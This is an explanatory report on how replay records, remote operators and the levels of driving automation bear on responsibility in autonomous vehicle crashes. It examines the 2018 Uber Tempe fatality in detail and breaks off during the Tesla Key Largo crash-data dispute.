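# Replay Records and Responsibility in Autonomous Vehicle Incidents: Route Decisions and Operator Overrides

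## Who decides, who can override, and what is recorded

"Autonomous vehicle" loosely means a car, truck or shuttle whose software does some or all of the driving. Some, like Waymo's robotaxis, carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Many more are private cars whose software steers and brakes while the owner is supposed to watch the road. When one of these vehicles hits somebody, drives past a stopped school bus or halts in a dangerous place, investigators have to find out what the software decided, what any human did, and which of the two had control at each moment. Their main evidence is the replay record, a collection of time-stamped sensor data, software decisions, control inputs, operator messages and video from which they can play the incident back.

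In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven autonomous vehicle companies about the staff who assist their vehicles remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), his office's summary of the replies, reports that all seven have such staff but none would disclose how often they step in. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of a robotaxi's decisions involve a person, and a reviewer has to check for human involvement in each incident.

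### Three layers of route decision

Take a robotaxi on its way to a railway station. A delivery van has stopped in its lane. By the time the robotaxi is past the van, its software has made route decisions of three sizes:

- The trip: before setting off, it picked Mill Street over the ring road.
- The manoeuvre: behind the van, it chose to pull out and pass when it could have waited.
- The path: it worked out the exact curve around the van, and the speed along that curve, for the next few seconds, and kept redoing the sum as the traffic moved.

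*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf et al., 2026) describes how software typically divides this work. Global planning chooses the streets from origin to destination. A behaviour planner then picks a predefined action, such as waiting or overtaking, a path planner plots a collision-free path for it, and a trajectory planner sets the speeds along that path. These planners depend on earlier modules that locate the car, identify nearby objects and predict where they will move. A control module then turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers group these modules into three stages called Sense, Plan and Act.

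Humans can intervene at any of the layers. A passenger who changes the destination changes the route, and a remote operator who tells the car to go round the van chooses the manoeuvre. Controlling the path from moment to moment requires a hand on the wheel or a direct link to the controls. A reviewer who confuses the layers can blame the wrong decision. If the robotaxi scrapes the van, the path may have been badly planned, or it may have been the best one available and the mistake was deciding to pass.

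SAE International, the engineering body whose vocabulary most regulators borrow, uses the term "dynamic driving task" for the manoeuvre and path layers and the monitoring they involve. The term excludes choosing the route. So when a company writes that its software performs the entire driving task, it isn't saying who or what chose the route.

### The levels and the people

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts vehicles into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for responsibility. At Level 2, which SAE calls partial driving automation and most people call driver assistance, the software steers and controls speed while a human remains the driver. From Level 3 up, the software is an automated driving system (ADS) and performs the whole driving task while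 it is on. A Level 3 system still needs a human ready to take over when prompted. Level 4 systems, which robotaxis use, bring the vehicle to a safe stop if something fails, but work only within set conditions (certain streets, speeds or weather) that engineers call the operational design domain.

The supervising driver of a Level 2 car has the most power and responsibility. She does whatever driving the system does not, decides when to switch it on, and takes over completely whenever she wants or needs to. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's guide to the SAE levels, adds that the system disengages immediately when the driver requests it.

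A safety operator in a test or early-service vehicle has much the same physical control, through a wheel and pedals that override the software. Her legal position is odder, because she monitors a system that officially already performs the whole driving task. California calls her a "human test driver". Under draft rules from the California DMV (2026), the state's motor vehicle department, having a person on board who monitors the car and acts as its fallback does not affect whether it counts as an autonomous test vehicle. A car can therefore be officially autonomous even when that person is the last protection against a crash.

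Senator Markey asked about remote assistants. SAE's definition of their role, as quoted by Shi and colleagues, covers "information or advice" that a distant human gives to a driverless vehicle when its ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. The assistant may answer a question, approve a plan the software has proposed, or suggest another. Motional, a robotaxi developer, gives the example of an agent who suggests two successive lane changes to get a car round a blocked pick-up area. The job can also go beyond helping the car drive. After a Waymo car struck a child in California, an agent in Michigan phoned the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

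Waymo told the senator that it has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, so agents do not each watch one car. When a car sends a request, an agent handles it, usually in seconds, and then returns to a pool to wait for the next car.

Every company told the senator that its software can refuse an assistant's suggestion. The driverless truck company Aurora (2026) wrote that its system follows a suggestion "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely". May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, wrote that its software may reject, adjust or delay one. Shi and colleagues explain that Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the vehicle to check any manoeuvre that the "technical supervisor" releases or proposes, and allows it to refuse if somebody could come to harm.

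A remote driver steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary that follows SAE, gives the remote driver the authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed, and adds that remote driving "is not driving automation". But *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) describes a "shared control" arrangement in which the vehicle evaluates each remote input and overrides those that would, for example, cause a collision.

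Tesla was the only company in the senator's survey to report that its staff may drive vehicles remotely, which it calls a last resort. An operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits the speed to 10 mph. Before accepting any command, the system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's condition. The software can therefore refuse to hand over control and can limit the operator's speed, but these checks don't assess whether the operator is steering in a sensible direction.

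### Where advice shades into driving

SAE's definitions differ in who performs the driving task in real time: the ADS under remote assistance, and the human under remote driving. While a Waymo car waits for a remote agent's answer, its software keeps detecting pedestrians and braking for them, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its queries before an agent replies. Under remote driving, the human sends a continuous stream of commands, and if that stream breaks, the car has no driver.

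An SAE interviewee in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) called the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving "one of the thorniest issues" in that year's revision of the standard. The companies also have a stake in where the line falls, since advice sounds much safer than remote control. Aurora says it led the drafting of the industry's guide to the subject, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case*. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* reports that the guide separates remote assistance from remote driving and also from dispatching (choosing destinations), even where one person does both jobs.

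Shi and colleagues propose a cleaner test, based on where the vehicle's software processes the human's message rather than on what the human does. The human has assisted if the message enters at the Sense or Plan stage, and has driven if it goes directly to the controllers or actuators at the Act stage. In their best example, a car has stopped for a dark patch on the road that could be an obstacle or a shadow, and a remote operator turns a steering wheel as if to drive straight over it. The car's software uses this input only as information that the patch is harmless, and the car then drives on under its own control. This counts as assistance even though the operator used a steering wheel.

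I find no ambiguity in the test as engineering, but it puts a burden on the reviewer.

Proof of the operator's role is in the vehicle's own log, at the point where the incoming message entered the software. Video of an operator turning a wheel or clicking a mouse is not proof on its own.

When a human suggests a path to the ADS, it is less clear which of them decides. Hans and Walter list four forms of remote assistance, taken from earlier engineering work: correcting what the software perceives, planning a path jointly with it, giving it points to drive through, and giving it a whole trajectory. (Hans works for Vay, a remote-driving company, and the paper argues for remote driving in many situations.) Each form leaves the ADS less to decide than the one before. A car that follows a human's trajectory is still "driving" by the test of Shi and colleagues if it checks the trajectory first,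 but the human has decided the manoeuvre and most of the path.

Waymo has a tool that comes even closer to remote driving. On a fast road, a specially trained agent could prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Waymo does not class this as remote driving, and wrote in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training. Whether that classification is right depends on where the steering angle is sent, to the planner or straight to the steering controller, and Waymo's description of the tool does not make clear which.

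A remote agent's yes-or-no answer can determine what the car does. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that during a power cut one December, its cars asked remote agents to confirm that they could cross junctions with dead traffic lights, and waited for an answer. The waits grew longer when requests surged. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin in January 2026 in which an agent answered "No" to a question about a school bus's signals, and a Waymo car then drove past the bus while it was loading children.

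Senator Markey's office cites Austin as a reason to doubt the companies' promise that their software ignores dangerous advice. The doubt seems fair, though the promise might hold for suggested paths, because an ADS can check a path against the objects its own sensors detect. The promise might fail when the ADS requests help interpreting a scene, because it does so when its own reading is uncertain and therefore has little to check the answer against. Shi and colleagues also warn that if an assistant marks an area as drivable, the software may disregard an object it had detected there. They would require the assistant to keep watching whenever advice takes the car outside its operational design domain.

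SAE's definitions establish only who was driving, but a human can make the decision that matters while the ADS is performing the driving task.

Britain and the EU define remote roles differently, which adds some confusion. The vocabulary of the British standards body BSI (2023) counts monitoring a vehicle "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" as remote driving, so a person who touches no control may be a remote driver in Britain. Its definition of remote assistance includes giving the software revised goals or tasks. EU law on fully automated vehicles, which the French transport directorate DGITM (2024) summarises, has a "remote intervention operator" who "shall not drive".

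### The records

Six kinds of record come up again and again in incident reviews.

- An event data recorder (EDR) saves a few seconds of vehicle data, such as speed and pedal position, around a crash. A car that passes a school bus illegally and hits nothing will normally leave no EDR record.
- A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) keeps a continuous record of when the automation was on, when it asked for a takeover and when control changed hands. It gives no reasons for any of this.
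- The full ADS log holds the material the software worked with: sensor data, detected objects, predictions, the chosen manoeuvre, the planned path and the commands to the wheels. The company keeps it, and outsiders usually need the company's help to read it.
- The remote-operations log holds the vehicle's request, the human's reply and the time of each. A good one also preserves what the human saw.
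- Cabin video shows where a driver or safety operator was looking and what her hands were doing.
- Outside cameras include dashcams, doorbell cameras and the cameras that some school buses carry on their stop arms. Their great merit is that the company under review does not control them.

Remote-operations logs are the least standardised of the six. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance software, and links the session to that person's user identity. May Mobility records the assistants' screens and logs each of their proposals in the vehicle's log, but does not keep the raw data stream from the car after the session ends. Tesla logs all remote actions. The companies wrote these descriptions themselves, for a senator, and the descriptions are not really tested until an incident occurs.

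Remote agents see the road slightly late, so timing needs particular care. Markey's office reports a one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between Waymo's cars and its US agents, and 250 milliseconds for its agents overseas; at Motional, the delay from car to agent is about 300 milliseconds. A car at 30 mph travels about four metres in 300 milliseconds. A reviewer has to align the vehicle's clock with the control centre's to establish what an agent could have seen when she answered. A small mismatch can make the record show the answer before the event it was about.

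### Three kinds of replay

Suppose the robotaxi did scrape the delivery van, and the company has the full log.

Playback means showing the recorded data again in time order without running the driving software. The reviewer sees the van as the sensors captured it, the label the software attached to it, the planned curve and the moment of contact. Playback is the closest of the three to raw evidence, but it leaves out anything the sensors missed.

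In resimulation, engineers run the driving software again on the recorded inputs. Using the same version tests whether they can reproduce the original decision. If they cannot, either the log lacks something that influenced the decision or the software does not behave identically each time. Using a newer version tests whether an update would have changed the behaviour.

Counterfactual replay resimulates an incident with one thing changed to test whether the outcome would have differed. For example, the van could stand half a metre further left, or the remote assistant could answer "wait". This kind of replay bears most directly on blame, but it also relies most on assumptions. Once the simulated car departs from what the real car did, the recorded sensor data no longer match what its sensors would detect from its new position, and the recorded cyclist behind it keeps reacting to the real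 car's movements. Engineers have to fill both gaps with models, one for the sensors and one for the behaviour of other people. A counterfactual result is therefore only as reliable as those models, and a reviewer should ask who built them.

### Who answers which question

Several bodies may study the same replay record for different purposes. In the United States the work divides roughly like this:

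| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Police, the NTSB, the company, experts in a lawsuit |
| Who had control? | The same people, mostly from logs |
| What was the probable cause? | The NTSB |
| Did anyone break the rules? | Police and traffic courts; NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator; state licensing agencies |
| Who pays for the harm? | Civil courts, or the parties by settlement |
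| Is anyone guilty of a crime? | Criminal courts, once a prosecutor brings charges |

Whether the driver or the system counts as having had control can depend on the time window used before a crash. NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes, uses 30 seconds. Tesla uses five seconds in its safety statistics for Full Self-Driving, its driver assistance system. If a driver takes over and crashes ten seconds later, the crash falls within the federal window but not Tesla's, even though the log is the same. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has asked whether NHTSA has evaluated this difference.

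The school-bus incidents show that several of these inquiries can run at once. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the product has a safety defect. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists a single media report, from Atlanta, as the starting point. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Education Week (2026) reports that police in Austin and Atlanta also issued traffic citations to the company. The NTSB is investigating the probable cause so that it can make recommendations, but it is not a regulator and cannot issue fines. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

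Powers vary by state. In California, police can now cite a company for a moving violation even when the car has no human driver (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces rules that also let the state limit a fleet's size, area, speed or operation in bad weather.

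A civil court decides who owes compensation, and it can divide liability among a driver, an operator and a manufacturer on the balance of the evidence. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant committed a particular offence. The defendant may be a driver, a safety operator, a remote worker or in some cases a company, but it cannot be the software, even if the log shows that the software made every decision.

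## Tempe, 2018: an Uber test car and its safety operator

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving division had fitted the SUV with a developmental ADS, which was driving at the time. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the SUV and was later criminally charged. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) calls the crash the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car.

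The software is long out of date, and its mistakes are a poor guide to how a robotaxi drives in 2026, but the public record is unusually full. Uber gave investigators data and video from the garage and from the SUV's 39 minutes on public roads. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out how the software interpreted its detections of Herzberg, almost tenth of a second by tenth of a second.

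Most of that data came from the company under review. A senior Uber manager and a Volvo director also belonged to the group that produced the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical study used in the final report. Investigators could check the SUV's speed and movement against Volvo's recorders, and the two sets of data matched. Investigators had no similar check on how Uber's software had classified Herzberg. Volvo's recorder for its collision-avoidance features was empty because those features switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

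### The last six seconds

The SUV was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop, driving in the right-hand lane at close to the 45 mph limit. Herzberg had left the median and was crossing from the SUV's left to its right. Investigators asked Uber for a playback of the sensor data and built this timeline from it. The software used the label "other" for unknown objects.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | What happened |
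|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still | Lidar (laser ranging) detects her, as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | Label changes |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | Label holds |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane | Label changes several times |
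| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Label changes |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Label holds |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's way | Software plans to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its way | Steering plan no longer works; braking suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Same | Suppression ends; alert sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown |
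| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the ADS |
| 0 | 39 | | | Impact |
| 0.7 after | 37 | | | Vasquez brakes |

The SUV slowed by nearly 6 mph before it reached Herzberg because its route had a right turn coming up at Curry Road. At 3.6 seconds before impact, the software had made a plan to slow down for that turn. Anyone with only the speed trace might think the software braked for her.

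The entry at 1.5 seconds before impact records a bad route decision at the smallest scale, the car's immediate path. The software classified Herzberg as a stationary object and planned to pass on her right, but she was walking in that direction. Three tenths of a second later, the car no longer had room to pass on that side.

### How a new label wiped out the old positions

Uber's software used an object's goal and tracking history to predict its path. It based the goal on the object's label, so it predicted that anything it labeled a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably follow that lane. The tracking history listed the positions where the sensors had already detected the object. The software needed more than one position to calculate direction and speed.

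Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's history and treated the object as if it had just appeared. This happened repeatedly over more than four seconds. For example, if the software called Herzberg a vehicle for three readings, each a little further to the right, those readings together would be decent evidence that she was crossing the road. If it then called her "other" on the fourth reading, it would stop using the three earlier positions.

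The software handled objects labeled "other" especially badly. It assigned them no goal, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the SUV's path. The remaining labels did little better. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg had kept the same label long enough for the software to build up some history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that is what vehicles and bicycles in a lane usually do.

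Classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian might have helped. Away from crosswalks, the software assigned pedestrians no explicit goal, but it could predict a crossing from their observed speed as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as one, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for jaywalking. Uber had good reason to expect jaywalking. Its test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for it.

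The wrong labels would have mattered much less if the software had kept Herzberg's earlier positions each time it relabelled her. Its sensors had followed her moving sideways for over four seconds before it detected an emergency, regardless of how it labelled her. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's position history when its label changed.

### Two accounts of the brakes

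The NTSB described the software's emergency braking twice, and the descriptions differ. The earlier one is in the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, from 2018.

| | Preliminary report (2018) | Final report (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Software recognises the emergency | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact |
| What counts as emergency braking | Deceleration above 6.5 m/s² | Deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that builds faster than 5 m/s³ |
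| Hard braking | Not enabled while the computer is driving | Held back for one second, then allowed only if it can prevent the collision |
| Alert to the operator | The system is not designed to give one | None when the emergency begins; a sound 0.2 seconds before impact |

Uber's software could brake in an emergency, although the preliminary report alone would suggest that Uber had turned emergency braking off. When the software recognised an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression and used it because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. If the danger remained after that second, and braking within the software's limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked up to those limits. If a collision was by then unavoidable,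 the car sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the speed of impact.

For the second before the alert, the log looks the same whether emergency braking is switched off or only delayed, because the car doesn't brake in either case. The log records when the software's plan changed, but investigators had to rely on Uber's explanation of its design to learn the rule behind the change. The preliminary report attributes its simpler version of that explanation to Uber.

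The correction about the alert probably makes little difference to how one judges Vasquez. She had looked up before it sounded, and a fifth of a second is too little time for a driver to do much in an SUV moving at 40 mph.

Rough arithmetic suggests how much the one-second suppression of braking mattered. From the logged speeds, the SUV was about 22 metres from Herzberg when suppression began. Police tests found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres if the brakes reached full force instantly, though real brakes take slightly longer. At the software's braking limit of 7 m/s², again reached instantly, the SUV would have hit her at about 17 mph. But the software also limited how fast braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would have been 30 to 35 mph, compared with the actual 39. Removing only the one-second wait would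 therefore have helped Herzberg rather little. The build-up limit looks like the bigger problem, and Uber later raised it from 5 to 20 m/s³.

### What Vasquez was looking at

The ADS log records almost nothing about Vasquez in those last seconds except that she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Those entries would fit a careful operator surprised by a pedestrian, which is roughly what she described to police when she said Herzberg "came out of nowhere".

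The operator told the NTSB that she had been attending to the tablet that operators used to communicate with the ADS. She said her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat, and that she had used neither until she called 911. The tablet's log is evidence against her account but doesn't disprove it. She last touched the tablet 19 minutes before the crash, and it displayed nothing after that which needed a response. She therefore wasn't tapping the tablet just before the crash, but she could have been looking at it, which the log wouldn't record.

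The inward-facing camera filled most of the gap. According to the NTSB, Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time that the SUV was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In roughly the last three minutes she looked there 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. On the first lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, on the same stretch of road where she would later hit Herzberg. Her final downward glance began about six seconds before impact and ended about one second before it. (Police had earlier put the moment she looked up at half a second before impact, as Fortune (2019) reported.)

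Before the drive, the camera recorded the safety operator in the garage taking a phone from her backpack and placing it at the bottom of the console, out of view. During the trip, it recorded the direction of her eyes but not what was on the screen. Tempe police therefore sought records from the companies behind the streaming apps on her personal phone. According to these records, her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip.

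The NTSB concluded from the video and the streaming records together that the operator's personal phone had distracted her. This is a strong inference, but a show can play without anybody watching it. In 2023 her lawyers said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone resting on her right knee, according to NHPR. She was not watching the road in either account, but if her lawyers were right, some of the distraction would have come from her employer's own software. Their account fits badly with her statement to the NTSB that she had put the work phone on the passenger seat and the personal one in her purse. She pleaded guilty, so no trial tested it.

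Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it considerably brighter than it appears in the video from the front of the car. Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before impact, starting with her shoes, which could suggest that no driver could have seen her in time. Four days after the crash, police had an officer in similar dark clothes stand at the edge of the road with a bicycle while another officer drove the same SUV towards her. The driver could see her from 637 feet away. The test made her easier to see, because the SUV was moving at 5 mph and the driver presumably knew where to look, but Herzberg was only about 350 feet away when the radar first detected her. The preliminary report had described her as crossing where the streetlights did not directly illuminate the road, while the final report found that they lit her path well enough for Vasquez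 to see her.

The NTSB then asked what an attentive driver could have done. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the SUV was still coming out of a curve, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lanes. The NTSB therefore calculated from the point where the SUV reached the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact and 243 feet from her. It found that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. Allowing for a driver who noticed her earlier, it estimated that Vasquez had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react.

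That estimate is probably cautious. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that the SUV needed to stop from the time left before impact, but the last moment to brake depends on stopping distance. From 44 mph the SUV needed about 70 feet to stop, a distance it would cover in little more than a second without braking. By that measure, an attentive driver had about 2.7 seconds on the straight before it was too late to brake.

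### Running the crash again

Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version of its software from September 2018, six months after the crash. According to the NTSB, the company reported that the new version correctly labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It also predicted that she would cross into the SUV's path and began braking more than four seconds before the time of impact, and the crash did not happen in Uber's simulation.

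The early part of this result is the most reliable, because the recorded data match the simulated car's position only until it brakes. Uber ran the test itself, on a crash whose details its engineers already knew. The September version also contained changes besides the ones relevant to this crash, so the result cannot show which change would have saved Herzberg. Software that brakes sooner may also brake unnecessarily more often. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

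Volvo ran a different simulation to find out what the SUV's factory-fitted collision avoidance system would have done if Uber had left it on. It tried 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the 20 variations the SUV missed her, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

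Those impressive numbers for a feature that Uber had disabled come from a model in which the sensors worked perfectly and Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. In the 17 good outcomes, the SUV slowed just enough for her to walk clear. She might not have kept walking, and the video shows her looking over her shoulder at the SUV about a second before it hit her. The pedestrian feature was also built to avoid or soften collisions at speeds up to 43 mph, and the SUV was going slightly faster.

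A physical test partly supports Volvo's result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, sent a standard Volvo of the same model and year towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either stopped short of it or slowed considerably.

Uber and Volvo had a technical reason for switching the feature off. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize commands if both systems issued them at once. The companies solved both problems within nine months of the crash.

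### The cause and the conviction

In November 2019 the NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to Uber's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

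The criminal cases were much more one-sided. The Maricopa County prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county. Polk (2019) replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. She said that the collision video probably did not show events accurately, and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat should have seen, and when. Her letter is dated eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about Uber's safety culture.

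Maricopa County took the case back and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in August 2020. She first pleaded not guilty, the Canadian radio station CKOM reported. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which the court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

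The NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars its reports from evidence in civil suits for damages. NHPR describes Vasquez's inattention as the "main cause" in the NTSB's view, and people often read a probable cause this way, as if it apportioned guilt. The NTSB's finding is consistent with Vasquez's conviction, but neither can substitute for the other.

### Was she a moral crumple zone?

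The researcher Madeleine Elish has argued that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone". *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) summarises her as claiming that operators may get disproportionate blame for failures over which they had limited control.

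Vasquez is a poor example of an operator who lacked control. She had a steering wheel, a brake pedal, a clear view and at least two seconds to react, and her only job was to use them. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. She had learned Uber's rule against phones in training. People whose attention drifts during a dull task deserve sympathy, but Vasquez chose to put a phone in the centre console and stream a television show for the whole trip.

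Elish's defenders can reply that a few seconds is too short a period for judging control. Research consistently finds that people are bad at monitoring automation and get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the ADS driving. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars, which let it run more of them. It had also switched off Volvo's braking and written software that, in an emergency, waited a full second for a human who might not be looking, without giving an alert. Uber filmed its operators but seldom watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its few checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and it dismissed nine of them. Uber therefore knew about the problem, and the true number was very likely higher, because it usually checked only after somebody had reported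 a possible offence.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He saw complacency in both Uber's operator and its management, which decided it could do without the observer because the tests were going well.

Vasquez was at fault, but she bore more than her share of the consequences. The idea of a moral crumple zone fits the criminal outcome much better than it fits the crash. Only she was convicted, even though the NTSB found that Uber's choices had contributed to her distraction.

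The available evidence may partly explain this. The replay record covers 39 minutes of driving and includes video from a camera aimed at the operator's face. No sensor recorded Uber's decision to remove the second employee in September and October 2017, which the NTSB learned about through interviews and company documents. A prosecutor can show a jury a woman looking down for five seconds, but proving that a safety culture was criminally bad takes much more work. This may be how criminal law's high standard of proof should operate, but it also means that better cabin video makes it easier to convict the operator without a matching gain in evidence against her employer.

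Experiments suggest that people outside the courts also readily blame the human. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi summarise earlier research in which participants blamed humans for crashes even when the automation shared control or restricted their ability to intervene. Zhai and colleagues found that people hold the human less responsible as the level of automation rises, partly because they think the human has less control. Yet people still assign some responsibility to the occupants of fully automated cars, partly because they expect the occupants to have foreseen the harm. Li and colleagues, however, found that participants held manufacturers and government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did.

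Yamazoe and Yamaguchi's own study is small, but it surveyed people who might one day be in a position close to Vasquez's. They asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about a future self-driving ambulance whose crew would not need to touch the wheel or pedals. Each respondent chose who would be most responsible for a crash and rated that party's share of the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 10.

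For ordinary driving, 21 of the 34 chose the onboard crew, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. For emergency runs, the figures were 19, nine and six. Thirty people gave the same answer both times. The 18 of them who chose the crew gave it an average of about 8.5 points out of 10.

Those are high shares for people who would not be driving. But the respondents were judging their own profession and may have been expressing a sense of duty more than a view about who causes crashes. The questions also did not specify whether the crew could have prevented the crash, which matters most in Vasquez's case. Since everyone answered about ordinary driving before emergencies, some may have repeated their first answer. One respondent would refuse to switch the system on at all if drivers might have to answer for crashes that happened under its control.

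## Key Largo, 2019, and Katy, 2026: Tesla drivers who pressed the accelerator

The Teslas that crashed in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 and Katy, Texas, in 2026 had Level 2 driver assistance, which a human driver had to supervise. This report includes them with the driverless cases because outsiders publicly tested the records of what each driver overrode. A federal jury heard the Key Largo evidence. A sheriff's office and the NTSB have published some of their findings on the Katy crash, and a criminal case is under way.

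The Key Largo driver was using Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed. The Katy driver was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also makes turns and stops at signals.

### The file that Tesla could not find

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee dropped his phone while driving his Model S on Autopilot. He bent down to look for it, and the car went through a T-intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. According to Tesla, McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

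Within about three minutes, the car had packed camera video, messages from its internal network and EDR data into a single file, known inside Tesla as a collision snapshot, and uploaded it to the company. After Tesla's server acknowledged receipt, the car "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking usually just removes a file's name from an index and marks the space as free, so the contents remain until something overwrites them. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Teslas did this routinely after such crashes. The deletion was therefore not sinister, but it left Tesla with the only copy that anyone could easily open.

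Police and lawyers spent the next five years failing to get it:

- In May 2019, Corporal David Riso, a homicide investigator with the Florida Highway Patrol, asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena. Riso testified that the lawyer told him a letter would do, and then told him what to write in it. Tesla sent him call logs and an owner's manual.
- In June 2019, Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told him it was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.
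- When the victims' side sued Tesla and asked for the snapshot, the company answered that it did not have the data.

In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker advising the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, objected strongly because starting the computer sets off automatic processes, including software updates, that can overwrite the space where an unlinked file sits. The two sides eventually agreed to let him work from a forensic copy. That October he opened the copy on his laptop in a Starbucks near Miami airport. Within minutes he found data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

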